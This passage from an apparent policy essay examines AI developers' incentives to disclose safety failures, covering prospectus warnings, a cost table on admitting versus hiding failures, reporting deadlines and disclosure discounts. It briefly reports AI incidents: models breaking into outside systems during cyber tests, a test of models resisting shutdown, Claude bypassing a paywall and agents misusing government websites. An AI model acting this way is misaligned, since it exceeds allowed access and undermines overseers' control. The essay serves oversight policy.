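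Companies may respond by saying less. Pao and colleagues advise them to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public because it is harder to compare with a legal or industry definition. They also say courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning boasts too vague to sue over. This is good advice for a client, but officials learn much more from a claim about a defined threshold. All three lawyers are partners at Cooley, one of the firms working on OpenAI's share listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

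### The prospectus beside the system cards

Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. It has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which also develops AI models, Boston 25 News reports. OpenAI does not seem to have published a prospectus yet, and may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

The length of a company's disclosures is a poor measure of its candour. If lawyers would include a warning whether or not the danger was real, readers should learn nothing from it. As journalists describe it, much of Anthropic's prospectus consists of warnings about what might happen, while its system cards and risk reports describe what did happen. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that the company's safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled". Anthropic's August risk report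 had already described the contractor chats on which its classifiers had not run. CBS News reports a warning that models could "resist shutdown", but the system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test and gives a rate.

Anthropic also expressed more confidence in its system card for Opus 5.5 than it did to investors. In the system card, it concluded that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. It told investors that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, NDTV Profit reports. These statements are compatible, since a company can reach a conclusion and admit that such conclusions may be wrong. But an official who has read only the system card might trust the conclusion too much.

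The prospectus is more useful where it describes specific events. Anthropic reported that models had reached outside computer systems during cyber tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, calls these failures "previously undisclosed", but they appear to be the same break-ins that Anthropic had reported in July and September. The company also warned that pauses in training, like the one over theft, could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. That warning would help an official work out how much a safety measure costs a developer, and system cards don't usually cover this.

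The approaching share sale may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose more. The risk section of the public prospectus was longer than the one in a confidential version Reuters had seen. On October 25, the day before the prospectus came out, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall without authorisation and collected voter counts for the state of Georgia. The counts were public totals, so the incident was minor. The timing could be a coincidence, but a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to disclose what it knows, because investors could later accuse it of leaving something out.

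### When admitting a problem costs more than hiding it

Penalties can also make companies less candid. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its safeguards failed. Admitting this would cost it $5 million in lost sales. If it hides the failure, there is a 10% chance of discovery, which would do $100 million in damage to its reputation. Hiding the failure costs $10 million on average, so the company should admit it.

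Now suppose legislators introduce a $20 million fine for safeguard failures. Admitting a failure then costs the company $25 million, made up of the fine and $5 million in lost sales. Hiding it costs 10% of $120 million, or $12 million. The fine was meant to make the company more careful, but it has also made hiding a failure cheaper than admitting it. The table compares some remedies, again with invented numbers.

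| Rule | Cost of admitting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $5 million | $10 million | Admit |
| $20 million fine for the failure | $25 million | $12 million | Hide |
| Same fine, but audits raise the chance of discovery to 25% | $25 million | $30 million | Admit |
| Same fine, plus $150 million for hiding the failure | $25 million | $27 million | Admit |
| Fine reduced to $5 million for prompt disclosure | $10 million | $12 million | Admit |

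Real companies don't always decide this way. Many executives would refuse to break a reporting law even if they could probably get away with it, and many employees would refuse to help an executive who tried. But the example shows why officials can't assume that tougher penalties will produce more information. It also shows why audits and penalties work best together, since even a large penalty for hiding something has little effect if nobody checks.

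Liability can also give companies a reason to disclose dangers. Almazora reports that Anthropic told investors it could face failure-to-warn claims, in which people say a company harmed them by not telling them about a danger. A published warning is a partial defence against such claims. This makes true warnings more likely, but it also gives companies a reason to warn about everything, so a vague warning that protects a company from lawsuits deserves less credit as an admission.

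A company could also avoid having to admit or hide a problem by never looking for it. Suppose a failure it didn't know about would also have a 10% chance of surfacing, but would cost only $40 million because nobody could accuse the company of a cover-up. The average cost would be $4 million, less than any figure in the table. Laws that punish companies for what they know can therefore discourage them from finding out. Connecticut's S.B. 5, for example, requires large developers to send their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk, according to Pao and colleagues. The summaries should make it harder for directors to ignore a danger, but investors could later use them to prove what the directors knew. A cautious manager might therefore discourage staff from putting their worries in writing.

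#### Mandatory reporting

A duty to report reduces the company's freedom to choose which findings to publish, but only if breaking it has consequences. In the example with a $20 million fine, adding California's maximum penalty of $1 million would raise the average cost of hiding the failure from $12 million to $12.1 million, which is still much cheaper than admitting it. Investors' lawsuits and European fines could make more of a difference, as could employees who know the law protects them if they speak up.

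A deadline can speed up reporting only once a company has discovered the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after discovering it. That would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour one, although the tip was probably not serious enough for either law to cover. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip. To reduce detection time, a law would have to require monitoring or let auditors search the company's records.

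Officials learn less about a company's sincerity from mandatory reports than from voluntary ones. They should usually accept this, because they learn more about the company's models and can compare reports from developers that would otherwise have published different things.

#### Protection for prompt disclosure

Legislators could also reduce the penalties for companies that admit a problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency already does this for pollution. If a company finds a violation through its own audits and reports it within 21 days, before a regulator or anyone else finds it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. The waiver doesn't cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm, and the agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

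A similar policy for AI would treat two of the 2026 cases differently. Anthropic found the break-ins from its cyber tests by searching its own records and published them a week later, so it would probably have earned a discount. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' misuse of two US government websites after researchers at Transluce alerted it, so it would pay the full amount unless it could show that it found the activity first. The discount would reward companies for admissions they could have avoided making.

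Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith. These testers would need it most when they look for problems without the developer's permission, as the people who spot undisclosed incidents often do.

Legal protection for companies that report problems needs limits. If it covered lawsuits by people a model had harmed, a developer could avoid compensating them by filing a report. Legislators could prevent this by reducing only the fines owed to the government. They could also deny the reduction to a company that keeps reporting the same failure, since officials already know about the problem and need the company to fix it.
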